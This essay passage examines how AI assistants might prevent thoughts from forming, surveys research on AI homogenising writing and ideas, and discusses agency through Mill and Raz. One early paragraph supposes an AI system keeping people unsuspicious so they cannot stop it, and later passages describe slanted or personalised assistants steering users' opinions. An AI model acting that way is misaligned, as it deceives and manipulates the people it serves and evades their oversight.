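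An assistant could weaken that motive by being helpful. Suppose the rents in Hanna's building go up, and all forty tenants ask their assistants what to do. Each gets sound advice on saving money and feels better, and none of them talks to a neighbour or wonders whether the increase was fair. This could happen without anyone planning it, but a landlord could also bring it about deliberately by offering tenants a free assistant, and so could a government that preferred its citizens to treat low wages as a budgeting problem.

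An AI system might also do this for its own ends. If people would try to stop it from achieving its aims, it would do better to keep them from becoming suspicious than to argue with them afterwards. Both this and the story about the tenants are conjecture.

Experimental evidence from internet censorship, rather than AI, suggests that lacking a motive to seek information can matter more than lacking access to it. In "The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?" (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone didn't lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Some students also received a temporary incentive to read foreign news. They kept reading it after the incentive ended, and their beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially. Many of the others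 apparently could have had the same thoughts but had no reason to look for the information that prompted them. The result is also encouraging, because a temporary incentive was enough to create a lasting interest.

### When prevention is wrong

Every upbringing prevents some thoughts from forming, as the example of the child from the fishing village showed, and this usually wrongs nobody. The political scientist Nelson Polsby made a related objection to theories like Lukes's. For every event there are endless alternatives that didn't happen, and he thought it inappropriate for outsiders to pick out the ones they consider important when the people concerned don't consider them important.

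Suppose Hanna has an AI tutor from the age of seven. It answers every question she asks, correctly and patiently, but never asks her any. At ten she wants to know why Rome fell, and the tutor clearly explains the invasions, plague and debased coins. A good teacher might have replied, "How could anyone know that?" The tutor doesn't ask this, and the question never occurs to her. At twenty-five she knows a great deal of history but has never compared two sources that disagree.

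Whether the tutor prevented anything depends on what it replaced. Suppose Hanna comes up with 25 questions of her own in a month with the tutor. She would have had 40 with a teacher who prompted her, and 10 in a crowded class where nobody had time for her. The tutor therefore leaves her with 15 fewer questions than the teacher would have, but 15 more than the class. Even if it replaced the class, it may have prevented some questions, because those 10 might have come from arguments with other children about what was fair, and they needn't be among the 25.

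The right baseline depends on the purpose. Parents who can't afford a private teacher should compare the tutor with the crowded class. The developer could probably make the tutor ask questions at little cost, so it's fair to compare the current tutor with that better version. A baseline can show whether the tutor prevented a thought, but not whether preventing it was wrong. There are at least four explanations of what would make it wrong.

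**A narrower range overall.** Joel Feinberg's essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) gives the best-known version of this idea. Feinberg argues that children hold some adult rights in trust until they are old enough to use them, and that others can violate these rights in advance. Cutting off a baby's legs violates its future right to walk down the street, though it can't walk yet. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg's trustee protects these rights partly against the child, so Hanna's fondness for her tutor wouldn't settle the matter. Feinberg also writes that education should send children into the world with as many opportunities as possible.

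Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* shows why children can't have a right to have every option kept open. Suppose a sect admits only people it baptised as infants. A father who declines the baptism permanently closes an option to his daughter, but he hardly wrongs her. Giving every child the means to pursue every option would also ruin parents or the state. Counting the thoughts people can have also doesn't show which ones are missing. The Party in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* could teach people a thousand new ideas about football and remove only the idea of political freedom, and they would have a wider range of thoughts than before.

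**Control by another's aims.** It seems worse for a ministry to order the tutor never to raise a question about the ministry than for a busy developer to leave the question out by oversight. But parents also bring up children according to their own aims, and Feinberg expects them to pass on their values. For Millum, when shaping someone's preferences is wrong, it is often because of the method, as with manipulation. This test is hard to apply to Hanna's tutor, which only stays silent. As with the slanted writing assistant, an accidental silence would affect her just as much as a planned one. Another person's aims can make prevention more blameworthy, but prevention can harm her without them.

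Hanna can't notice the lack of a question she has never thought of, just as the child from the fishing village can't notice the lack of a farmer's thoughts. Every upbringing hides most of what it leaves out, so this inability can't be what makes preventing thoughts wrong. It does make a wrong harder to correct, particularly if every child has the same tutor. If some of Hanna's cousins have a teacher who quizzes them, she may notice at a family dinner that they ask questions she doesn't.

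**Inability to recover.** If Hanna joins a local history society at twenty-five and within a few months is asking who wrote each document and why, the tutor delayed her habit of questioning but didn't take it from her. If people have to acquire that habit in childhood, as they mostly do a native accent, her case is closer to that of Feinberg's baby. Nobody yet knows which is true. Prevention can also be wrong even when people recover. Activists coined the term "sexual harassment" not long after Wood's claim failed, but she had already gone without her benefits. The people of Gary breathed dirty air for 13 years longer than their neighbours.

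Preventing thoughts from forming seems most clearly wrong when it damages a capacity that a person needs to find other thoughts for herself. Millum distinguishes capacities from options. A child who loses her legs loses the capacity to walk, which is much worse than losing access to particular walks. Questioning is also a capacity, and with it Hanna could later find many of the thoughts that her upbringing left out. A tutor that never mentioned Rome would therefore harm her less than one that taught her all about Rome and never left her wondering.

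That is close to the weakest reading of Feinberg that Millum considers, on which the right protects only the development of a child's capacities. Millum thinks hardly any philosopher would dispute this reading. *No right to an open future* argues that the child's interests and other, uncontroversial rights already justify whatever is sound in claims about such a right. Even this weak reading would require a tutor to leave some of the questioning to the child, though it would let the developer teach almost any syllabus.

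The idea that a tutor of this kind would stunt a child's questioning is still a conjecture, and a child who gets good answers might ask more. In the opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) give a reason for concern: schools and books teach ways of reasoning that pupils have to adapt and apply for themselves, whereas an LLM can supply the finished reasoning. Experiments on learning with AI support part of this, but they measured how well students solved problems, not how many questions students thought of.

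### Thought without words, and dissent under propaganda

Newspeak would probably fail to prevent thoughts, because people can think without words. In "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought" (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review studies of people who have lost most of their language to brain damage. Some of them can still do arithmetic, work out causes and reason about what others believe. One of Fricker's own examples is similar. Wendy Sanford suffered from postnatal depression in the 1960s without having any concept of it, and came to understand what it was in 45 minutes of discussion with other women.

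Orwell accepts that people could still entertain dissenting ideas in a vague, wordless form. Words seem to help people keep an idea and build on it. "Number as a cognitive technology" (Michael Frank and colleagues, 2008) reports that speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers, could match a row of objects while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Lacking a word may therefore not stop people from having a thought, but could stop them from turning it into an argument that others can repeat.

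A further objection is that dissent has survived regimes that controlled nearly everything people read and heard. Lukes describes the work of James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and prisoners and concluded that they mostly pretended to consent while voicing dissent in private. Lukes himself points to Czechoslovakia in 1968. When its communist government relaxed its controls after twenty years in power, people's reactions suggested that their earlier acceptance hadn't been genuine.

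These cases suggest that propaganda is much better at silencing people than at preventing their thoughts. But many of the Czechs of 1968 had grown up before the communists took power, so the regime had to change ideas they had already formed. Scott's dissenters also needed somewhere their masters couldn't hear them. If people do their private thinking with an assistant that the government controls, the government can influence that thinking too. Dissidents may also use AI to escape such control, for example by running a model on their own computers. These cases can't show which effect would be stronger, because no past regime could take part in its citizens' private reasoning.

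### Freedom of thought in law

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may limit how people act on a belief, for instance to protect public safety, but they may not limit thought itself. Courts have seldom had to say what this means. Alegre's *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* attributes that partly to an assumption that nobody could reach our inner thoughts. According to *How does the law protect our thoughts?* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), there is still no consensus on what the right protects or what "thought" means.

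O'Callaghan and Shiner, in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, ask why the law should deal with thoughts that people keep to themselves. They mention the fears that others might read someone's thoughts or force her to change them, both of which concern thoughts she already has.

Shaheed's *Freedom of thought*, a 2021 report by the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, examines the scope of the right to freedom of thought. A summary in EEAS's *Freedom of Thought*, from the European Union's diplomatic service, says that the right is absolute, covers "thought on all matters" and may have four elements: people don't have to reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states should foster an environment in which people can think freely. Only the last clearly extends to thoughts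 that haven't formed, but it is also the vaguest, and a rapporteur's report doesn't bind states.

The text of Article 18 partly supports a broader reading. It protects the freedom "to have or to adopt" a belief, and a person can only adopt a belief she doesn't yet hold. But the article forbids only coercion that would impair this freedom, and a tutor doesn't coerce anyone by never asking a question. It also requires states to respect parents' liberty to have their children taught religion and morals according to their own convictions, so it allows a good deal of prevention. An absolute right against having any thought prevented would make every upbringing illegal, so a court would have to choose a baseline to avoid that result.

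Yildirim-Vranckaert argues in *The right to construct yourself and your identity* that human rights law does not adequately protect people in practice from manipulation that threatens their ability to construct their own identity. A right to construct an identity would cover the formation of thoughts better than a right to keep the thoughts one already has. For children, Article 29 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) may already be more useful than Article 18, because it says that education should develop a child's abilities to their fullest potential. Hanna could argue that questioning is one of those abilities. But both treaties bind states, not companies, so she would have to show that her government should have regulated the tutor. The United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

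## Homogenisation: whether people's writing and ideas are becoming more alike

Hanna's cousins might ask the question her tutor never raised, but only if their upbringing left out different things from hers. There may be fewer such differences as more people learn and write with the same few models. The *Nature* news feature *Bland new world* (1 September 2026) is about whether AI is making everyone think the same.

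The question of whether people's writing and ideas are becoming more alike combines four things that could converge: the answers of AI models, the texts people write with AI, the way people speak and write without it, and their beliefs or ways of reasoning. Any of these can converge without the others. For example, employees could all send emails drafted by the same model and still disagree with each other. There is plenty of evidence about models and AI-assisted texts, much less about unaided speech and writing, and almost none about reasoning.

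### How researchers measure similarity

Most studies use a separate model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a set of $n$ texts, researchers usually average the cosines of all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A higher average means a less varied set.

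Every text in a set can improve while the set becomes less varied. Suppose Hanna and two classmates each write a story about the sea, first alone and then with an AI assistant, and a teacher marks the stories out of ten.

| Writer | Mark alone | Direction of arrow alone | Mark with AI | Direction of arrow with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | 5 | 0° | 7 | 40° |
| Tom | 6 | 60° | 8 | 60° |
| Aisha | 4 | 120° | 7 | 80° |

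The stories the pupils wrote alone have cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, averaging 0.17. With the assistant, the cosines rise to 0.94, 0.94 and 0.77, averaging 0.88. All three pupils got better marks, so each has a good reason to keep using the assistant. Only someone who reads all three stories would notice that they now resemble one another.

Real scores are harder to interpret. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that AI answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11. But answers to the same request scored about 0.7 even when their ideas differed, as when one compared time to a river and another compared it to a thief. These answers still shared a topic, a typical length and a chatbot's style. So a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two texts share 80% of their ideas, and a high average is hard to interpret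 without knowing how people would score on the same task.

A measure can also miss convergence. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, a study of applications to four US universities, proposes that LLMs can make vocabulary more varied while making ideas more alike. Someone who measured only vocabulary would then conclude that the essays had become more varied.

### Why models give similar answers

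In pre-training, an LLM learns which continuations of a text are common, and it does best when its probabilities match the real frequencies. If 60% of writers compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 10% to a weaver, an ideal model would give those answers in the same proportions. Its answers would be as varied as the writers', although they would reflect whoever wrote most of the training text. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025), a theoretical paper, is therefore only partly right to argue that this training objective reduces variety because it treats rare patterns as noise.

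Developers can reduce variety by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely continuations. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If we apply this to the whole metaphors, the river's share rises from 60% to 78%, while the thief's falls from 30% to 20% and the weaver's to 2%.

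Preference training can narrow the answers further, even when raters only slightly prefer one. Suppose a model is equally likely to offer the river or the thief, and raters prefer the river 55% of the time. Under the usual formula for reward models, the river then scores about 0.2 points higher. The standard version of this training, if it works perfectly, multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing the model. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the river's share rises from 50% to 88%, and the thief's falls to 12% even though raters preferred it 45% of the time.

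Reward models may also favour some answers over others that people consider just as good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended requests. It found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less closely on answers that people considered about equally good. Training on such scores could push a model towards one of several good answers even when people consider the others just as good.

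Models from rival companies may resemble one another because their developers train them on much of the same internet text, and some may also train on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but say that the causes remain unclear because companies don't publish their training details. Some kinds of convergence don't require retraining. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems repeatedly described and regenerated their own images until they settled on bland stock scenes.

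### How alike models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and reported detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

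In the study's best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% mentioned a river, but only 3.3% mentioned weaving. When they gave 15 newer models a similar request, 80.5% of the answers still mentioned a river. The rest used rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier, which shows that the models can produce other ideas without special instructions. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it makes the models look more repetitive than they usually are.

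Some of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured arises because the answers respond to the same request. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. But pairs in the original study exceeded that score two to three times as often, so the shared request explains only part of the similarity.

Neither study can show that models' answers are less varied than people's, because neither has a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and perhaps most people would do so if a researcher asked.

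In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared 22 models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests. Each model and person listed unusual uses for an object such as a fork, wrote a chain of words in which each suggested the next, and named ten words that were as unrelated as possible. Because the answers are short lists, similar ideas are easier to distinguish from a similar writing style. The main statistical comparison used seven models from different developers so that several versions of one company's model wouldn't inflate the result.

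Individually, the models looked creative. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they scored at or slightly above the human average on most of the tests. But their answers were much more alike than the people's, so switching to a different company's chatbot may do less to restore variety than people expect. The result comes from lists of words produced by models from around 2024, so newer models writing arguments or stories could do better or worse.

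Even identical models wouldn't make their users' work identical, because people ask for different things, such as a poem about a dog or help with a tax letter, and can reject or rewrite what the model offers. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether convergence among models makes people's work more alike.

### What happens when people write with AI

An early experiment found the same pattern as in Hanna's class. In "Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content" (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. According to Wenger and Kenett's summary, writers with AI help produced more creative stories than those without it, but their stories were more similar to one another. The gains in quality went mainly to the less creative writers. A publisher who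 judged each story separately would have had good reason to prefer the AI-assisted ones.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of this kind, which contained 61 separate estimates of the effect. People who worked with AI produced more similar results than people who worked without it, and selective publication of positive results didn't explain the difference. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the analysis, puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, a score from the AI group would be higher than one from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

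The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when almost any answer would do, as in listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer compare this to design fixation, but on a much larger scale. An example shown to an engineering class limits only that class's ideas, whereas a popular chatbot can give millions of people the same starting point in the same week.

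AI can also make one group's writing more like another's. In "AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances" (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, with or without AI autocomplete. Liu Xia reports that the suggestions made writing within each country more alike and made the Indians' wording more like the Americans'. Indian traditions such as Diwali were described as generic celebrations.

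An average similarity score doesn't show that one group's writing changed more than the other's. If the assistant's suggestions already sound American, an American writer can accept them and still sound like herself, while an Indian writer has to reject them to do the same. The experiment found that people wrote differently while the suggestions were on the screen, not that anyone later celebrated Diwali differently or came to think of it as a generic holiday.

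### Everyday writing and speech

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues looked for convergence outside the laboratory in an August 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. They also had three older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) rewrite thousands of human-written texts. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, but 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the originals.

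So the rewriting changed people's wording much more than their meaning. It also made programs that predict personal characteristics from a person's writing six percentage points less accurate. For example, the models weakened the link between pronoun use and extraversion, although the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained. This could matter to psychologists who use language to assess patients, but it doesn't mean that the writers' personalities changed.

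The rewriting test shows how AI changes a text when somebody uses it, but not how much everyday writing has changed. Particle.news' *Study Finds AI Tools Shift Opinions* mentions an analysis of Reddit posts, news and preprints that found stylistic variety declined after ChatGPT's release. Liu describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific papers in the Web of Science database. It found that after ChatGPT's release, researchers each published more papers, and their papers became more alike in content and style.

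The finding about content is important because it goes beyond wording. But before-and-after comparisons like these can't easily separate the effect of AI writing tools from other changes in the same years. For example, scientists often move to new subjects, and AI has been one of the most popular since 2022. If a chemist and a sociologist both start writing about LLMs, their papers will become more similar even if neither uses an LLM to write.

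Evidence about what people say or write without AI is scarcer. In "Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication" (2024), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that speakers in recorded talks used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help. Also, a newly popular word at first adds an option, so it makes speech more uniform only once people stop using the alternatives.

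A few of the experiments that de Rooij and Biskjaer reviewed gave people a new creative task after they had worked with AI. The results suggest that the convergence carried over to the new task. This is the most direct evidence that AI affects the ideas people have without its help, but it comes from few studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call it preliminary.

### Whether thought is converging too

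In their opinion article, Sourati and colleagues argue that AI is making thought more uniform, along with wording. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Models reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, which over-represents wealthy, English-speaking populations.
2. Very large numbers of people use the same few models.
3. People often accept a suggestion that seems good enough instead of working out their own.
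4. In doing so, they take on the model's way of framing and reasoning about a subject as well as its words.
5. So people's language, perspectives and reasoning become more alike.

They add that the resulting texts can become training data for later models, which would reinforce the pattern.

There is good evidence for the first two steps, and the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people followed most of the AI's wrong answers, support the third. The fourth step is the difficult one. Sourati and colleagues discuss language, perspectives and reasoning in turn, but the evidence they and others have gathered for each is of a different kind:

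| | Evidence about models | Evidence about people | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | AI rewriting narrows the range of styles | Some everyday writing has become less varied since ChatGPT | That writers mean more similar things |
| Perspectives | GPT-3.5's answers to surveys of values varied less than people's | People who write with a slanted assistant move towards its view | That views vary less across a population |
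| Reasoning | Models' answers cluster more tightly than people's on some tasks | People who get ideas from ChatGPT produce more similar ideas | That people reason more alike without AI |

The evidence on language mostly concerns wording. Sourati and colleagues argue that variation in language reflects deeper differences in how people think. Even if so, losing that variation would not necessarily make people think more alike. If a hundred people hire the same translator, their letters will sound alike in French, but their thinking will not change.

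Researchers gave GPT-3.5 value questionnaires a thousand times. Its answers were less varied than those of people from different cultures, and closer to those of people in rich Western countries. This study measured the model's answers rather than people's views. The co-writing experiments found that people's opinions shifted, but did not show that they became less varied. Researchers could test this with little extra work by comparing the spread of opinions before and after, as well as the average.

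Sourati and colleagues also worry that the success of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, may discourage intuitive or abstract reasoning that is harder to write down. They cite a test in which GPT-4o had to classify vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule. Reasoning step by step made it four times slower to learn the right labels, because it overlooked the exceptions. That's a good reason for developers not to rely on one method, but it doesn't show that people are adopting the model's habits. To support their view of how people might pick up those habits, Sourati and colleagues cite research showing that when a group recalls an event together, its members tend to remember the same details afterwards and forget whatever nobody mentioned. An assistant that gives millions of people the same reminders could have a similar effect, though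 this is still an analogy.

The experiments on ideas come closest to providing evidence about thought, because deciding how to improve public transport involves more than choosing words. But most of them compare finished ideas, which people may have copied from the AI without changing how they would approach the next problem. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks studies that follow people's reasoning over years of use. Until such a study is done, the claim that thought is converging is a reasonable hypothesis with some support from short experiments.

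### Evidence against broad convergence

The average effect in the meta-analysis is small. De Rooij and Biskjaer also say that it doesn't show a loss of creativity, since a person's work can improve while becoming more like other people's. A small effect on each person could still matter if almost everyone uses AI for almost everything, but it doesn't add up across users. If everyone's ideas become a third of a standard deviation more alike, the population's ideas are still only slightly more alike. The effect would have to build up with repeated use to become large, and nobody has measured how it changes over years.

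Liu reports that more and more people deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, and Particle.news mentions research that identified groups of writers who have kept distinctively human styles. Similarly, a fashion loses its appeal once everyone has adopted it. But people can avoid only the influences they notice. A writer who deletes "delve" may keep the outline that the assistant suggested, and most participants in the co-writing experiments didn't notice the assistant's slant.

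Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, points out in Liu's article that globalisation has reduced variety by some broad measures, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. The article also argues that culture is highly resilient because people want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that others will mistake their words for a machine's. This is a good reason not to assume that a short-term decline in variety will continue for decades. But new online subcultures don't bring back the languages that have died out. They also grew out of people talking to one another, and it's uncertain whether they would form as easily among people who talked mostly to an AI assistant.

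AI systems can produce varied work on some kinds of task. In an earlier study, 73 teams of researchers analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and they chose very different methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. On average, Codex tried about 18 statistical models per attempt and Claude Code tried 53, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. The agents' estimates were broadly similar to the researchers'. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' variety of methods and Claude Code exceeded it.

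This counts against the idea that AI always settles on one standard approach. But the agents could try many models in each attempt without the attempts differing from one another, and in some respects they were more uniform than the teams. Codex, for example, used the most basic kind of regression in 95% of its attempts. The agents could also search the web, where the original study was already public, so some of the variety in their methods may have come from that study. Even with varied methods, instructions could sway the conclusions. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of attempts in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed.

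Ghafouri offers a more optimistic theory, in which convergence eventually leads to new ideas. When models describe every field in the same plain terms, people in one field can more easily borrow from another. An Alzheimer's researcher, for instance, might notice that an AI-designed compound shares a feature with one for cancer. Variety would fall at first, then recover as people combined ideas from different fields. Printing may have followed a similar path, since it gave scholars across Europe identical texts to build on. Ghafouri presents no data showing that AI will do the same, and expects a recovery only if people treat the model's output as raw material instead of accepting it as finished.

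### Ways to restore variety

Users can ask a model for less typical answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor across 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and another told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. All five made the answers more varied by most of the embedding measures. Among answers that expressed one recognisable idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% with the most effective rewordings. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and many more answers expressed no single recognisable idea, so some of the extra variety may come from vivid phrasing.

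Other simple remedies have worked less well. Wenger and Kenett told models to be more creative, which made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's. Dolan reports that when they increased the randomness of the models' word choices, the models wrote nonsense. Asking a model to write as a particular kind of person can produce a caricature. Sourati and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration and began by saying it couldn't see the US-Mexican border.

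Developers can also change the training. Liu describes DARLING, a 2025 method that rewards a model for variety as well as quality. A simple version would multiply an answer's quality score by the share of the model's other answers that express a different idea. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors, of which eight use a river and have a quality of 8, and two use a thief and have a quality of 7. Each river metaphor differs from two of the nine others, so its reward is $8 \times 2/9$, or about 1.8. Each thief metaphor differs from eight of them, so its reward is $7 \times 8/9$, or about 6.2. Training would then make thief metaphors more common until their advantage disappeared. An unusual but worthless answer would get no reward, because its quality score would be zero.

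The dispute about the metaphors is partly about whether the remedy belongs in training. Jiang and colleagues want training to play a part because it makes variety the default, whereas other methods rely on users knowing about them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that prompts can't solve the problem, and that companies could add such prompts without involving users. Liu mentions a technique of this kind from researchers at Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the model first identifies the type of task and then chooses a prompt that encourages variety. For an algebra problem, the prompt might ask for several ways to reach the correct answer, so that the pupil sees more than one.

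People can preserve some variety by waiting to use AI until they have ideas of their own. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that using AI harms creativity most when people are still looking for ideas. People can also give the model more of their own material, such as writing samples or details of their lives.

More varied output still might not replace what people would have written. Sourati and colleagues ask how anyone can distinguish variety that comes from human experience from variety that a model has manufactured. An autocomplete tool that suggested ten festivals at random would score as varied on any measure of similarity, but its suggestions wouldn't reflect how an Indian writer's family celebrates Diwali.

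## Whether thinking alike means losing agency

If AI makes people's ideas more alike, whether they have lost agency depends on how they came to agree, which a similarity score can't measure.

### Four cases

Half of a class thinks there is a largest prime number. Their teacher shows them Euclid's proof that there isn't one. If you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so at least one prime is missing from the list. Each pupil checks the steps, and by the end of the lesson everyone agrees. The pupils have lost no agency, because each of them followed the reasoning and could have objected to a faulty step.

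Next, the class writes about standardised tests with the slanted writing assistant, and everyone comes to favour abolishing them. Their opinions have converged just as much, but hardly any pupils could say what changed their minds. This would be a loss of agency even if abolishing the tests were the right policy. In Hila's terms, the pupils who checked the proof grasp the reasons for their belief, while these pupils have relied on a source without checking whether it was reliable.

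Now suppose each pupil has a personalised assistant that has learned what keeps that pupil talking. It nudges Tom, who likes to rebel, towards wanting to abolish all exams, and Aisha, who is proud of her marks, towards wanting more of them. The class ends up more divided than before, though none of the pupils worked out their position for themselves. Marchal and colleagues expect future assistants to remember a user's history over long periods and anticipate her needs, which might make such steering easier. In experiments so far, though, personalising arguments has added little to their effect.

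Finally, Hanna and her brother, now middle-aged, have to decide how to care for their mother. They have the same facts and discuss them for months without consulting an assistant. Hanna wants their mother to live with her, while her brother prefers a nursing home near their mother's friends. Each understands the other's reasons and still disagrees.

| | They end up agreeing | They end up disagreeing |
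|---|---|---|
| They reasoned for themselves | The class that checked the proof | Hanna and her brother |
| An assistant steered them | The class with one slanted assistant | The class with personalised assistants |

So people can think alike without losing agency, and lose agency without thinking alike.

### What homogenisation is evidence of

When many people's views converge, something they have in common probably caused it. That could be a slanted AI assistant, but it could also be a good argument, a new law or a recession. Convergence is stronger evidence of steering when people were less likely to agree without being steered.

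Convergence is more suspicious on questions that usually divide thoughtful people. Suppose free discussion of exams would leave 1 class in 20 nearly unanimous, while a slanted assistant would leave 10 in 20 nearly unanimous. Near-unanimity is then ten times as likely with the assistant, so it's a good reason to investigate. On a question about prime numbers, a proof and a persuasive assistant might both produce agreement almost every time, so the agreement would not be evidence of which one caused it.

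Researchers could give some schools an assistant with the opposite slant. If opinions about exams followed the assistant, the pupils couldn't all be responding to the same good reasons. Researchers could also ask pupils to defend their view against an objection they hadn't heard before. Neither test measures how varied the pupils' opinions are, so both would also work on the class with personalised assistants, where a study of homogenisation would wrongly find no problem.

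This leaves open whether homogenisation tends to cause a loss of agency. There are three main arguments that it does, or that it damages something closely related.

### Mill on opposing views and ways of living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that people need to encounter different opinions and ways of living to develop their own. In the second chapter, *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, he applies this even to true opinions. He argues that people who never hear anyone challenge an opinion forget the reasons for it, and eventually much of what it means, so they hold it as a "dead dogma". They also can't know that it's better supported than the alternatives without knowing the arguments for those alternatives.

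Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. Pupils can understand a theorem by learning its proof without meeting someone who denies it. This exception covers the class that checked Euclid's proof. But in morals, politics and the business of life, Mill thinks most of the case for an opinion consists of answering the case for rival opinions.

In the third chapter, Mill extends the argument from opinions to ways of living. He says people develop judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them, and someone who merely follows custom makes no choice. Following the German thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, he argues that human development requires "freedom, and variety of situations". A society could leave everyone legally free and still provide too little variety, if everyone read the same things and had the same hopes and fears.

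The argument concerns the variety of views people encounter while forming their own. A generation that argued its way to agreement may have exercised its agency fully, even if little variety remains. But its children will grow up among people who agree, so they will have to look harder for someone to argue with. Homogenisation is therefore more likely to harm people whose abilities are still developing than the adults whose views converged.

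An assistant could supply some of the missing opposition. Hanna can ask it at any hour for the best case against her opinion, which few Victorians could have done. Mill accepts that if an important truth has no real opponents, people should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could find. But he prefers opponents who believe what they say, because a teacher's summary of their views doesn't show how hard they are to answer. Hanna also has to think of asking, and an assistant that tends to agree with her may not prompt her to.

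In 1859, Mill feared that schooling, trade and better communications were making Europeans so alike that Europe would stop improving. All three spread widely, yet Europe went on to produce relativity, votes for women and modern art, which is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts. Perhaps people need less variety than Mill believed, or perhaps the same developments brought in new ideas faster than they removed old differences. An AI that reaches everyone could also bring in new ideas while removing old differences.

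### Raz on having enough options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives autonomy three conditions, which Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* summarises as the capacity for autonomy, an adequate number of significant options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. The conditions are separate, so someone with plenty of options can still lack autonomy because an AI assistant manipulates her, as can someone who is free of manipulation but has nothing worth choosing.

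Raz's example of the second problem is a man who has fallen into a pit. He has enough food to survive, but his only choices are ones like whether to eat now or later. Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that the man may have fallen without anyone pushing or tricking him. Even then, he isn't leading his life on his own terms.

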